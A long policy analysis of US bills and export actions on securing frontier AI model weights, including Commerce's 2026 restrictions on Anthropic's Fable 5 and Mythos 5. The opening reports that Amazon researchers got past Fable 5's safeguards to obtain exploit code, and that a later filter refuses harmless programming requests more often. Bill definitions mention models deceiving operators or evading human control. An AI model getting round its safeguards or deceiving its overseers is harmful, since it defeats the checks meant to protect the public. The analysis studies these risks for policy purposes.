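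Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The administration considered this serious. David Sacks, the White House's former AI chief, said the technique made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. Every model it later tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

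Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He relied partly on a power in the 2018 act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power. Lutnick did not rely on the ground concerning weapons of mass destruction.

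Commerce's legal position was doubtful in at least two ways. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter also treated use of a hosted model as an export, against BIS's published advice. Commerce might have answered that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by questioning it, without getting the weights. Anthropic itself has complained of Chinese companies doing this. But Harvard Law Review points out that the rules don't treat the release of object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can work backwards from object code to source code.

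A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Commerce began to ease the controls three days later. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, in which Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, so the court may never rule on whether they were lawful.

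Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did in return. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but harmless programming requests are now refused more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, quick notice of serious ways around their safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

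Nobody had stolen anything, and the dispute was not about the security of the weights. The letter did not require Anthropic to guard the weights better, and neither the new filter nor the early testing would stop a thief. The letter may have made the models less safe in one respect for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that a control on the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because they were neither citizens nor permanent residents.

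The controls also did nothing about models from other countries. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model with open weights within days of the letter. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that an export control "can buy friction and time" but not safety, because similar abilities were appearing elsewhere. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, was soon advertising its own model as free of the risk of export controls. A security duty would also do nothing about foreign models, but it would be less likely to drive foreign customers away, since they could keep using the American model.

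### Is a new statute still needed?

These episodes weaken one argument for the ENFORCE Act. McCaul said in 2024 that Commerce lacked clear authority over AI systems, but a little over two years later it had written a detailed rule on weights and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Commerce's authority looks reasonably solid for weights but remains in doubt for hosted models. That doubt did not stop Commerce from getting what it wanted, because Anthropic complied within hours.

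The threat of another letter may give Commerce more influence over developers than any single license. On the day Lutnick eased the rules for Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate, according to S&P Global (2026). Commerce could use the same pressure to demand better protection for model weights. Every leading American developer has foreign customers and staff, so few could easily refuse.

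But a demand of this kind would depend on who was in office and what they thought of the company. The 2025 rule went through a public process and lasted four months. The letter to Anthropic came with no published standard that another developer could follow, and it arrived during a bitter dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Kessler said the letter had not needed review by other departments. Members of both parties questioned him about how the bureau was working, and the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. McCaul had already responded in June with *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed new rules for handling the licenses that such letters require.

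Anthropic and Rozenshtein both concluded that Congress should write a proper process for blocking dangerous models. The case for this is strong, because an agency that can shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users should have to state what the company did wrong and how to fix it. But such a law would govern the release of models, and it could pass without addressing their theft.

The case for a security duty rests on a limit of export law that the two episodes did not change. Export law controls where a developer sends its model and who may use it, but a thief's main target is likely to be the copy in an American data center, where the company may lawfully keep it. Commerce could press for better protection of that copy only indirectly, by holding up the developer's foreign business until it improved its defenses at home. S. 5616 would have required developers to meet CISA's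 standards whether or not they exported anything.

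## Would federal testing, audits or pre-release review make weights more secure?

Export law barely applies to the copy of a model that a company keeps in an American data center. Several bills from 2025 and 2026 would send government testers or outside auditors to the company.

Testing whether a model is dangerous does not prevent its theft, so federal testing, audits or pre-release review protect the weights only if someone also checks how well the company guards them. Each bill's effect on the security of weights depends on whether it sets a security standard, who writes that standard, and who checks that the company meets it.

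### The Energy Department's testing program

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licenses for AI companies in 2023, introduced a testing bill on September 29, 2025. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a program for evaluating models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

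The testers would estimate how likely a model is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, deception of the model's operators, threats to infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties or the labor market. It also covers the "risk of weaponization" by a foreign adversary, a terrorist organization or another enemy of the government. The bill does not name chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so the department would have to decide how much effort to devote to them.

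Every covered developer would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needs for the program. That could include the model's code, training data and weights, the software that runs it, and a detailed account of how the company trained it. A developer that refused could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million a day, whereas S. 5616 made that amount the maximum.

The ban on deployment applies only to developers that don't cooperate, so one that handed over everything could release its model even if the testers had found that it gave real help with a nerve agent. The department would send the company a formal report, and within 360 days it would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, including nationalization.

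S. 2938 would not require developers to protect their weights to any standard, and nobody would inspect their defenses. The department would develop "recommended containment protocols", which might include advice on preventing theft, but companies would not have to follow them. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action on the bill since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

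### Would the government's copy be a new target?

The bill might even make theft easier. The department would have to store what it collected, and the bill has no rules for how. The weights alone are enough to run a model, and the code, data and training details would also give a thief much of what they need to build the next one. If several developers complied, a single break-in could expose material from all of them.

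How much this matters depends on where the department keeps the material. It has guarded nuclear weapons secrets for decades, and it could put the weights on an isolated network that is harder to enter than anything at the company. The company would then be the easier target for a thief. Even a well-protected copy adds some risk, because more staff and contractors can reach the weights. The bill also doesn't guarantee an isolated network. It calls for classified testing, but officials can keep results secret while running the model on ordinary computers.

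The department could avoid most of the problem by working on the developer's servers. Under the bill, the materials "may include" weights, so officials could decide they did not need them. The developer can give testers access to a version of the model without safeguards while keeping the weights on its premises. Some tests require retraining the model, for example to see how quickly its refusals disappear, but testers could probably do that on the developer's premises too.

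The worry is a good objection to S. 2938 as written, but a weak one to government testing in general. Congress could address it by adding a sentence or two requiring the department to test on site where possible and to protect any copy it takes at least as well as the developer does.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It was 269 pages long, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and much of it concerned jobs, research and education.

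The part on frontier models would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework that covered the security of model weights. Outside verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have checked whether the framework was good enough and whether the company was following it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also lists a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, on whether existing protections for weights are sufficient.

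The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also reported opposition from industry and labor groups. Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that some form of regulation was coming anyway, and that Congress had to choose whether it would be a clear national one.

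On July 23, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan and four colleagues introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, dropped the draft's study of weight security but strengthened several of its other provisions.

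The bill addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model can pose this risk by giving help that is "not publicly available" with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. Information available elsewhere in much the same form does not count, unless the other source is an AI model of the same general kind, so a developer could not excuse its model by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answers.

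The definition covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, as well as from its development, use and deployment. Badly guarded weights could therefore count as a catastrophic risk before anyone has used the model.

A developer's duties depend on its size, and the larger ones must also do everything the smaller ones do.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents |
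| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

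Obernolte defended this design by saying it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. However, a developer's size is a poor guide to which weights need guarding. A young company could spend $3 billion from investors on a very capable model and sell almost nothing. With less than $50 million in revenue, it would not count as large and would have no duty to secure its weights. A thief might well target it instead of a bigger company with better defenses.

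### How strong is the FRONTIER Act's security duty?

The bill requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company secures "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". Unlike S. 5616, it leaves out weights that the developer has already published.

Without minimum requirements, a company could write an undemanding framework and easily comply with it. To prevent this, the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for frameworks. The requirements would have to address every subject on the bill's list, including the security of weights, and the under secretary would have to review them every year. S. 5616 set no deadline for its security standards.

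The under secretary could require security close to RAND's SL3, or only require companies to describe their security in more detail. The bill does not specify which attackers the weights should be safe from, and its rulemaking provisions do not require the under secretary to consult CISA or the NSA, the agencies that know most about break-ins.

The bill also has a drafting flaw. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply to violations of section 4, which requires the framework but does not expressly require it to meet the under secretary's minimum requirements. The sponsors evidently meant it to, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes the frameworks as conforming to those requirements. A company facing a large fine could still argue in court that section 4 does not require this.

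The yearly auditor would check whether the company is following its framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor would be entitled to see records and systems and talk to staff, but the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and not copy or remove anything. This would bring outsiders close to the weights without creating the extra copy that S. 2938 might.

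An audit of this kind cannot show that the framework is good. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) found a related weakness in a blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint's audit would test a company against its own framework, so it would not reveal whether the company had left important matters out of its public reports.

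For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act adds a licensed verifier who judges whether the framework is adequate. The verifier can recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the corrections, although the under secretary could require that by regulation.

The verifier's standard is a poor test of security because protection counts as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that earns billions and helps millions of people might pass with mediocre security, even if a modest expense would make the weights much harder to steal. The verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct, so its main reason to be strict would be the risk of losing its license.

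### After a theft

The FRONTIER Act would require any frontier developer, whatever its size, to tell the under secretary within 72 hours once it has good reason to believe that someone has accessed, altered or copied its weights without authorization. The earlier draft allowed 15 days for serious incidents, and S. 5616 did not require a report. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell the police within 24 hours.

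The government could also act before a theft. If the secretary of commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use, and make the restriction depend on "specified safeguards or security measures". Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, discovers foreign hackers in its network while training a model that is already good at designing toxins. The secretary could order Larkfield to stop training until it had moved the weights to isolated storage. The order would in effect set a security standard for that one company, enforced by fines of up to $10 million a day.

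Such an order would come too late once the hackers had the files. It binds the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but a foreign intelligence service would ignore it. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the same week, has the same limits. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

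The sponsors say this emergency power would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That might have ruled out a letter like the one that shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026, though the Commerce Department could say it had acted on other grounds.

The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September 9. One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee markup that month. He also wanted to add language on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026). Containment means keeping a model inside the systems where its developer intends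 it to run, which requires some of the same controls as preventing theft.

### Review by the NSA

Two other proposals from 2026 would have the NSA examine models. The agency's AI Security Center is already responsible for writing guidance on preventing theft.

Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require a company to give the center access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A company that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. After that, it would owe at least $100,000 a day.

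The NSA could not block the release. It would give the company "voluntary security guidance" on threats to the model and on preventing foreign actors from using it for hacking, surveillance or weapons development. The fines would run for each day that the model is available without the company having obtained this guidance, so they would give the company a strong reason to obtain the guidance but no reason to follow it.

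A new board at NIST would recommend cybersecurity measures and ways to assess the risk from employees with access to models. Recommendations on these subjects are among the most useful for preventing theft, but the bill treats them as voluntary best practices. Reporting security incidents would also be voluntary.

Like S. 2938, Warner's bill could create a new target for intruders. It is unclear whether "access" to the weights means a copy at the NSA or a connection to the company's servers. The NSA is better equipped than most agencies to guard a copy, but the bill would also have it run a test-bed where infrastructure operators, outside researchers and other agencies could try out models before release. These users would work in a secure environment and would not need direct access to the weights. Each group would still need accounts and connections, which would give an intruder more possible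 entry points. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill for fiscal 2027 proposes a similar facility, but companies would submit their models voluntarily.

The text Warner's office published has no bill number and names no committee, and there is no sign that the Senate has acted on it.

The second proposal comes from Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors of the NSA playbook bill. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to submit frontier models for government review but ruled out compulsory licensing. Gottheimer called the order a step in the right direction but said its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

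According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, he and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18. The bill would reportedly require developers to give the NSA full access to powerful models before release, to evaluate their potential for cyberattacks and for helping to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Mills does not list nuclear weapons, and does not mention any duty to protect weights or any rule on how the NSA would protect what it received. It is also unclear whether a bad result would stop a release. No committee appears to have voted on the bill.

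| Proposal | Must developers secure their weights? | Who sets the standard? | Who checks security? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | No | Nobody | Nobody | Only if the developer won't cooperate |
| Great American AI Act draft | Yes, if large | The developer, in its framework | Licensed verifier | Apparently not |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if large | The developer, above a federal minimum | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Yes, in an emergency |
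| Secure A.I. Development Act | No | Nobody; advice is voluntary | Nobody | Only if the developer withholds access |
| American AI Security Act, as reported | None reported | None reported | None reported | Unclear |

### Theft before release

A review that starts shortly before a model's release leaves the weights unexamined during some of the time when they most need protection. Suppose a company finishes training a model on January 10 and plans to release it on June 1. Under Warner's bill, it would have to give the NSA access by May 11. In the four months before that, its engineers would test the model, adjust it and probably use it in their own work. A thief who copied the weights in February would have a working model before the NSA had looked at it.

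The period before January 10 also matters, because developers save copies of a model during training, and a late copy may be nearly as capable as the finished model.

A review tied to release tends to leave the widest gap for the most dangerous models. A company worried about what its model can do has good reason to delay the release, limit it to a few partners, or keep the model for internal use. If it never puts the model on the market, the review never takes place, but the weights stay on its servers and are just as valuable to a thief.

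Reviewing models earlier would help only a little. If the NSA learned in January that Larkfield's model was good at designing toxins, it could warn the company to tighten its security. Even if Larkfield listened, it would need months to build isolated storage or vet its staff, and those defenses would have to be in place before training began.

S. 2938 covers a developer as soon as it takes steps to begin a training run, so the Energy Department could ask for materials long before release. But since the bill has no security standard, asking early would mostly mean that the government had its copy for longer.

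The FRONTIER Act comes closest to closing the gap, because its security provision and its rule on reporting theft apply whether or not a model has been released. A large developer's framework must cover all of its frontier models and explain how the company decides whether to use one internally. The company must also send the under secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Some of the gap would remain. The bill defines a frontier model by the operations already used to train it, so a partly trained model might not qualify until it passed 10^26 operations. A company that has just become a large developer would also have 90 days to produce its first framework, and its best model might be finished by then.

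### Can anyone measure the danger?

The science of testing is also immature. Khan notes that specialists have no agreed methods for evaluating a model's chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber capability, and that OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop them with the companies it is supposed to measure. There are also few, if any, certified assessors. Her larger fear is that Congress will override state AI laws first, leaving no working replacement during the years it takes to develop the methods and certify assessors.

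She wrote about the blueprint, but much of her criticism also applies to the bills. Under the blueprint, a company could release its model if the government had not finished testing it by a deadline. Warner's 21-day period has the same effect, because his bill does not require a company to wait for the NSA's conclusions. Three weeks is also very short for biological testing. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and its results for one generation of models were still inconclusive.

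The drafters' main reply, built into the bills, is that the methods will develop through testing. The stated purpose of S. 2938 is to give Congress evidence for later rules, so it does not need a settled pass mark at the start. Warner's board would have to work out how to evaluate dangerous capabilities and revise its methods periodically. The FRONTIER Act would require each prospective verifier to propose its own methods and show how it would keep them current, and a verifier whose methods became obsolete would lose its license.

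This answer is reasonable for a program that gathers information, but less convincing for the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, who have to judge adequacy. The largest developers must hire a verifier starting a year after the under secretary licenses the first organization able to do the work. If nobody qualified for several years, these developers would have only the yearly audit against their own frameworks. Khan suggests that with about five frontier laboratories in the country, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry.

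She also warns about vague terms. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, officials had not settled which incidents companies must report. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this problem by explicitly naming the theft of weights, so a company would not need to work out how dangerous the stolen model was before reporting the theft.

The lack of agreed tests is a much smaller obstacle to securing weights than to judging how dangerous models are. An auditor can check whether a single employee could copy the files, or whether an alarm goes off when terabytes leave the network, without knowing how much the model would help someone make a chemical weapon. Congress could therefore require security now and leave the tests for later. It would still have to decide which companies should pay for it, and without a reliable measure of danger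 it would have to use a cruder one, such as training compute or revenue.

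## How does each proposal decide which models must be secured?

The bills define which models they cover mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, or by capability, meaning what the model can do. S. 5616 and the FRONTIER Act, the two bills that would require developers to protect their model weights, both use compute. The bills that use capability would cover more of the models that could help someone make a weapon, but none of them would require anyone to secure a model.

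### Tests based on compute

Under S. 5616, the Senate bill from December 2024, a model must meet three conditions to be covered. Its developer must have used more than 10^26 operations to train it. It must be "broadly capable, general-purpose" or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be "accessible to users in the United States".

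The second condition seems to cover specialist scientific models, but the first would exclude most of them, because a model that works only with DNA or protein sequences usually needs far less computing than a chatbot. President Biden's 2023 order on AI addressed this by setting a separate limit, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but S. 5616 has no such limit.

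Whether S. 5616 covers a model does not depend on the model's weapons capability. That capability matters only later, when the developer evaluates the model before release and when the secretary of commerce advises Congress on changing the definition of a covered model. The secretary would have to send any recommended changes at least every two years and base them on models' ability to pose CBRN or cyber risks. The bill calls a recommended change an "alternate definition", but Congress would apparently have to pass another law before it took effect.

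S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, has one test for the model and another for the company. The model must be a "foundation model", one that learned from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many tasks. Its training must also have taken more than 10^26 operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, so a developer can't stay under the limit by splitting the training into stages. A university could therefore become a "frontier developer" by downloading a model just below the limit and training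 it a little further, though it wouldn't have the security duty.

That duty applies only to large developers, and the leading companies easily meet the minimum of $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money presumably pays for serving customers and would not count as development, but the rest must still be far above the minimum.

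The act would require even a very large company to secure only its frontier models. The company would not have to protect the weights of a model trained with just under 10^26 operations, or report their theft.

### Tests based on capability

The temporary definition in the House's *ENFORCE Act* (2024) covers a system that "exhibits, or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security. These tasks include automated hacking, evading human control, and "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for experts or non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons.

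The bill was about exports, but its wording would suit a security law well. It covers a dangerous model even if the developer sells it with safeguards, which a thief could remove. It also covers a model that "can reasonably be expected" to have dangerous abilities, for example because those abilities appeared unexpectedly in a very similar model. The Commerce Department could therefore have covered a model before anyone tested it.

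Commerce could have considered "technical and non-technical factors" for the permanent definition, so it might still have chosen a compute threshold. The House committee amended the bill before approving it, according to LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024), and the amended text may have defined the covered systems differently.

H.R. 3919, the House bill on the NSA playbook, leaves the choice to the agency's director. The test is whether theft of the AI would pose a "grave national security threat", and one example is a system that can "match or exceed human expert performance" in CBRN matters. The bill sets no compute threshold, and its definition can include models that aren't on the market and AI that the government develops itself.

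Only this test depends directly on what would happen after a theft, which is what should matter in a security law. But it gives companies no way to predict the director's decision. That would have done little harm in H.R. 3919, which would only have produced advice, but a company that risks a fine of $1 million a day needs to know whether the law applies to it.

Senator Warner's testing bill, now numbered S. 5061, has the broadest wording. The text from his office (2026) covers any model, or system combining several models, that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. Unlike the ENFORCE Act, it doesn't require the modification to be foreseeable. Read literally, it might cover almost any model, since someone with enough computers and data could retrain a weak model into a dangerous one. Officials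 would apply the definition using the NIST board's evaluations, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

### How "baseline risk" would work

S. 5616 applies a capability test only to models that have already met the compute test. The developer's evaluation compares the model with a baseline of what a person could do without any covered model.

The bill doesn't specify who this person is. A virologist and a high school graduate start from very different baselines, so the same chatbot might help one much more than the other. The office would have to choose one baseline or set several, and decide how much time, money and laboratory equipment to assume.

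The compute threshold creates another problem, because the baseline excludes covered models but includes all models below 10^26 operations. Suppose 10 of 100 testers can complete a planning exercise using only the internet, and 40 can with a covered chatbot from Larkfield, the imaginary developer. The chatbot adds 30 successes. If another company then releases a model below the threshold, and 38 testers succeed with it, Larkfield's chatbot adds only two, although it is just as dangerous as before.

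This makes some sense for a decision about release, since blocking Larkfield's chatbot would no longer achieve much. But the office would have no power over the other company's model either. As models below the threshold improved, the evaluation would find fewer problems with those above it. The duty to secure weights would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the evaluation.

The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing to a competitor's, however little compute the competitor used.

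### Three imaginary models

Suppose Larkfield is now large enough to meet the FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests, and has three models:

- an internal model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, which its researchers in California use every day but which it will never release, and which nobody has tested for weapons knowledge;
- a public chatbot, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which performs at the level of a human expert in biology;
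- a small biology model that designs proteins for drug companies, and is useful mainly to trained scientists.

A company's strongest model can be one it has not released. Charts that Anthropic published in December 2026 include three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology publication. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released.

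| Proposal | Main test | Internal model | Public chatbot | Biology model | Security duty for covered models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Over 10^26 operations, accessible to US users | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | General model over 10^26 operations, plus company size | Yes | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 operations | Yes | No | No | No |
| ENFORCE Act (temporary definition) | Dangerous capability, present or foreseeable | Probably | Probably | Possibly | No |
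| H.R. 3919 | NSA director's judgment of the harm from theft | Possibly | Probably | Possibly | No |
| Warner's S. 5061 | Dangerous capability, present or possible | Not while it is off the market | Probably | Possibly | No |

None of the proposals would require Larkfield to secure the chatbot, its only model with proven expert skill in biology. The chatbot's compute is a fifth below the threshold. The ENFORCE Act would probably have covered the chatbot, but only to control its export and related activities, and H.R. 3919 would have given Larkfield advice that it would not have had to follow.

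The biology model is also far below the threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would exclude it at any size because it isn't general-purpose. Under the capability tests, coverage depends on whether its designs would help someone make a weapon. The ENFORCE Act expressly includes help for experts, so the model could be covered even though a beginner could do little with it. H.R. 3919's comparison with human experts is harder to apply to a program that does only one task but does it better than any person.

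The NSA's guidance under section 6601, which has no definition of its own, could cover all three models, but only as advice.

### Would S. 5616 miss the internal model?

S. 5616 clearly does not cover the chatbot or the biology model. It is unclear whether it covers the internal model. The public can't use that model, but Larkfield's researchers are people in the United States who do, and the bill never defines "users". The bill also has a separate term, "deploy", for giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, but it does not limit its coverage to deployed models.

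The part of the bill on pre-release review provides a stronger argument. Anyone "seeking to deploy" a covered model must first evaluate it and notify the government. If a model met the definition only after the public got access, the review would never apply to a first release. "Accessible to users" must therefore include more than public access.

A court could count employees and testers as users, in which case the bill would cover the internal model. Or it could read the bill to include any model that the developer intends to offer to Americans, which would preserve the review but exclude a model that Larkfield will never release.

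Larkfield would defend the second reading by arguing that the condition must exclude something and that almost every American developer has staff who use its models. The government could answer that the condition would still exclude models that foreign companies keep out of the American market. The government probably has the stronger argument while Larkfield's researchers are using the model. Its argument would be weaker for a finished model sitting unused on a server, even though a thief would gain just as much from stealing that model. Congress could have avoided the dispute by leaving out the condition.

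### Most of the year's Claude models fall below the line

The gap below 10^26 operations exists in practice. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic as saying that many took "considerably less". According to the same post, the company clarified that the totals include the later stages of training.

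If either S. 5616 or the FRONTIER Act had been in force, Anthropic would have had no federal duty to secure the weights of most of its new models. However, a commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the statement does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. If even one model did, the FRONTIER Act would have required the company to write a security framework. The smaller models might also have benefited if Anthropic kept them on the same servers, but the act would not have required it to do so.

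Kaplan's disclosure shows that a company can build a frontier model without crossing the threshold, so the threshold no longer separates the most capable models from the others. The disclosure doesn't establish that any particular model below the threshold could help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's own policy, which is based on capability, could require strict protection for a model that neither bill would cover.

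According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly said that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier developers, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

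Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would combine the lower figure with a test of company size, which a developer would meet with more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require these companies to maintain a "robust security program".

This proposal would cover Larkfield's chatbot if Larkfield were big enough. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, it would also cover a young company that spends heavily but sells almost nothing. It would still not cover the biology model. Anthropic acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and says a capability threshold may eventually make sense.

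McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden competitors.

### Compute or capability?

The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer knows before training starts how much compute a model will use. If Larkfield plans to use 50,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they will together perform 2 × 10^19 operations a second and pass a total of 10^26 after about 58 days. A law could therefore require Larkfield to have its defenses ready on the first day of training, before it has a model worth stealing.

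Larkfield could also use this calculation to avoid the law. If it stopped training after 46 days, the model would have used 8 × 10^25 operations and Larkfield would have no duty to secure it. Or Larkfield could have its internal model answer millions of questions and train a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model would gain some of the larger one's ability, but the operations used to write the answers might not count towards the smaller model's total.

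A regulator can check compute more easily than capability, but only if it can inspect the developer's training records. Otherwise, it would have to accept the developer's own figure. Developers usually keep their totals secret, and outside estimates can be far off. Kaplan's figures show that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude had typically been too high.

More seriously, a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. McCandlish attributed many recent gains in capability to better algorithms instead of more compute. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a skill that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take only 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. Cheaper chips cause the opposite problem, because more companies can afford to train harmless models that exceed the threshold.

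The FRONTIER Act addresses only that second problem, because it lets the under secretary of commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. When setting the threshold, the under secretary must consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency", yet better algorithms are the best reason to lower it. The sponsors may have wanted to reassure small companies that an official could not bring them under the law later. But Congress would have to act each time the threshold became too high, as it would under S. 5616 and S. 2938.

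A capability test avoids this problem because it covers a dangerous model however the developer trained it. But, like a review tied to release, the test may come only after the weights have spent weeks on poorly guarded servers. It also requires agreed measurements, which specialists still lack, and a company could delay the duty to secure its model by not testing it. The ENFORCE Act reduces the incentive to avoid testing by covering models that people can reasonably expect to be dangerous, although a developer could dispute whether its model resembles an earlier one.

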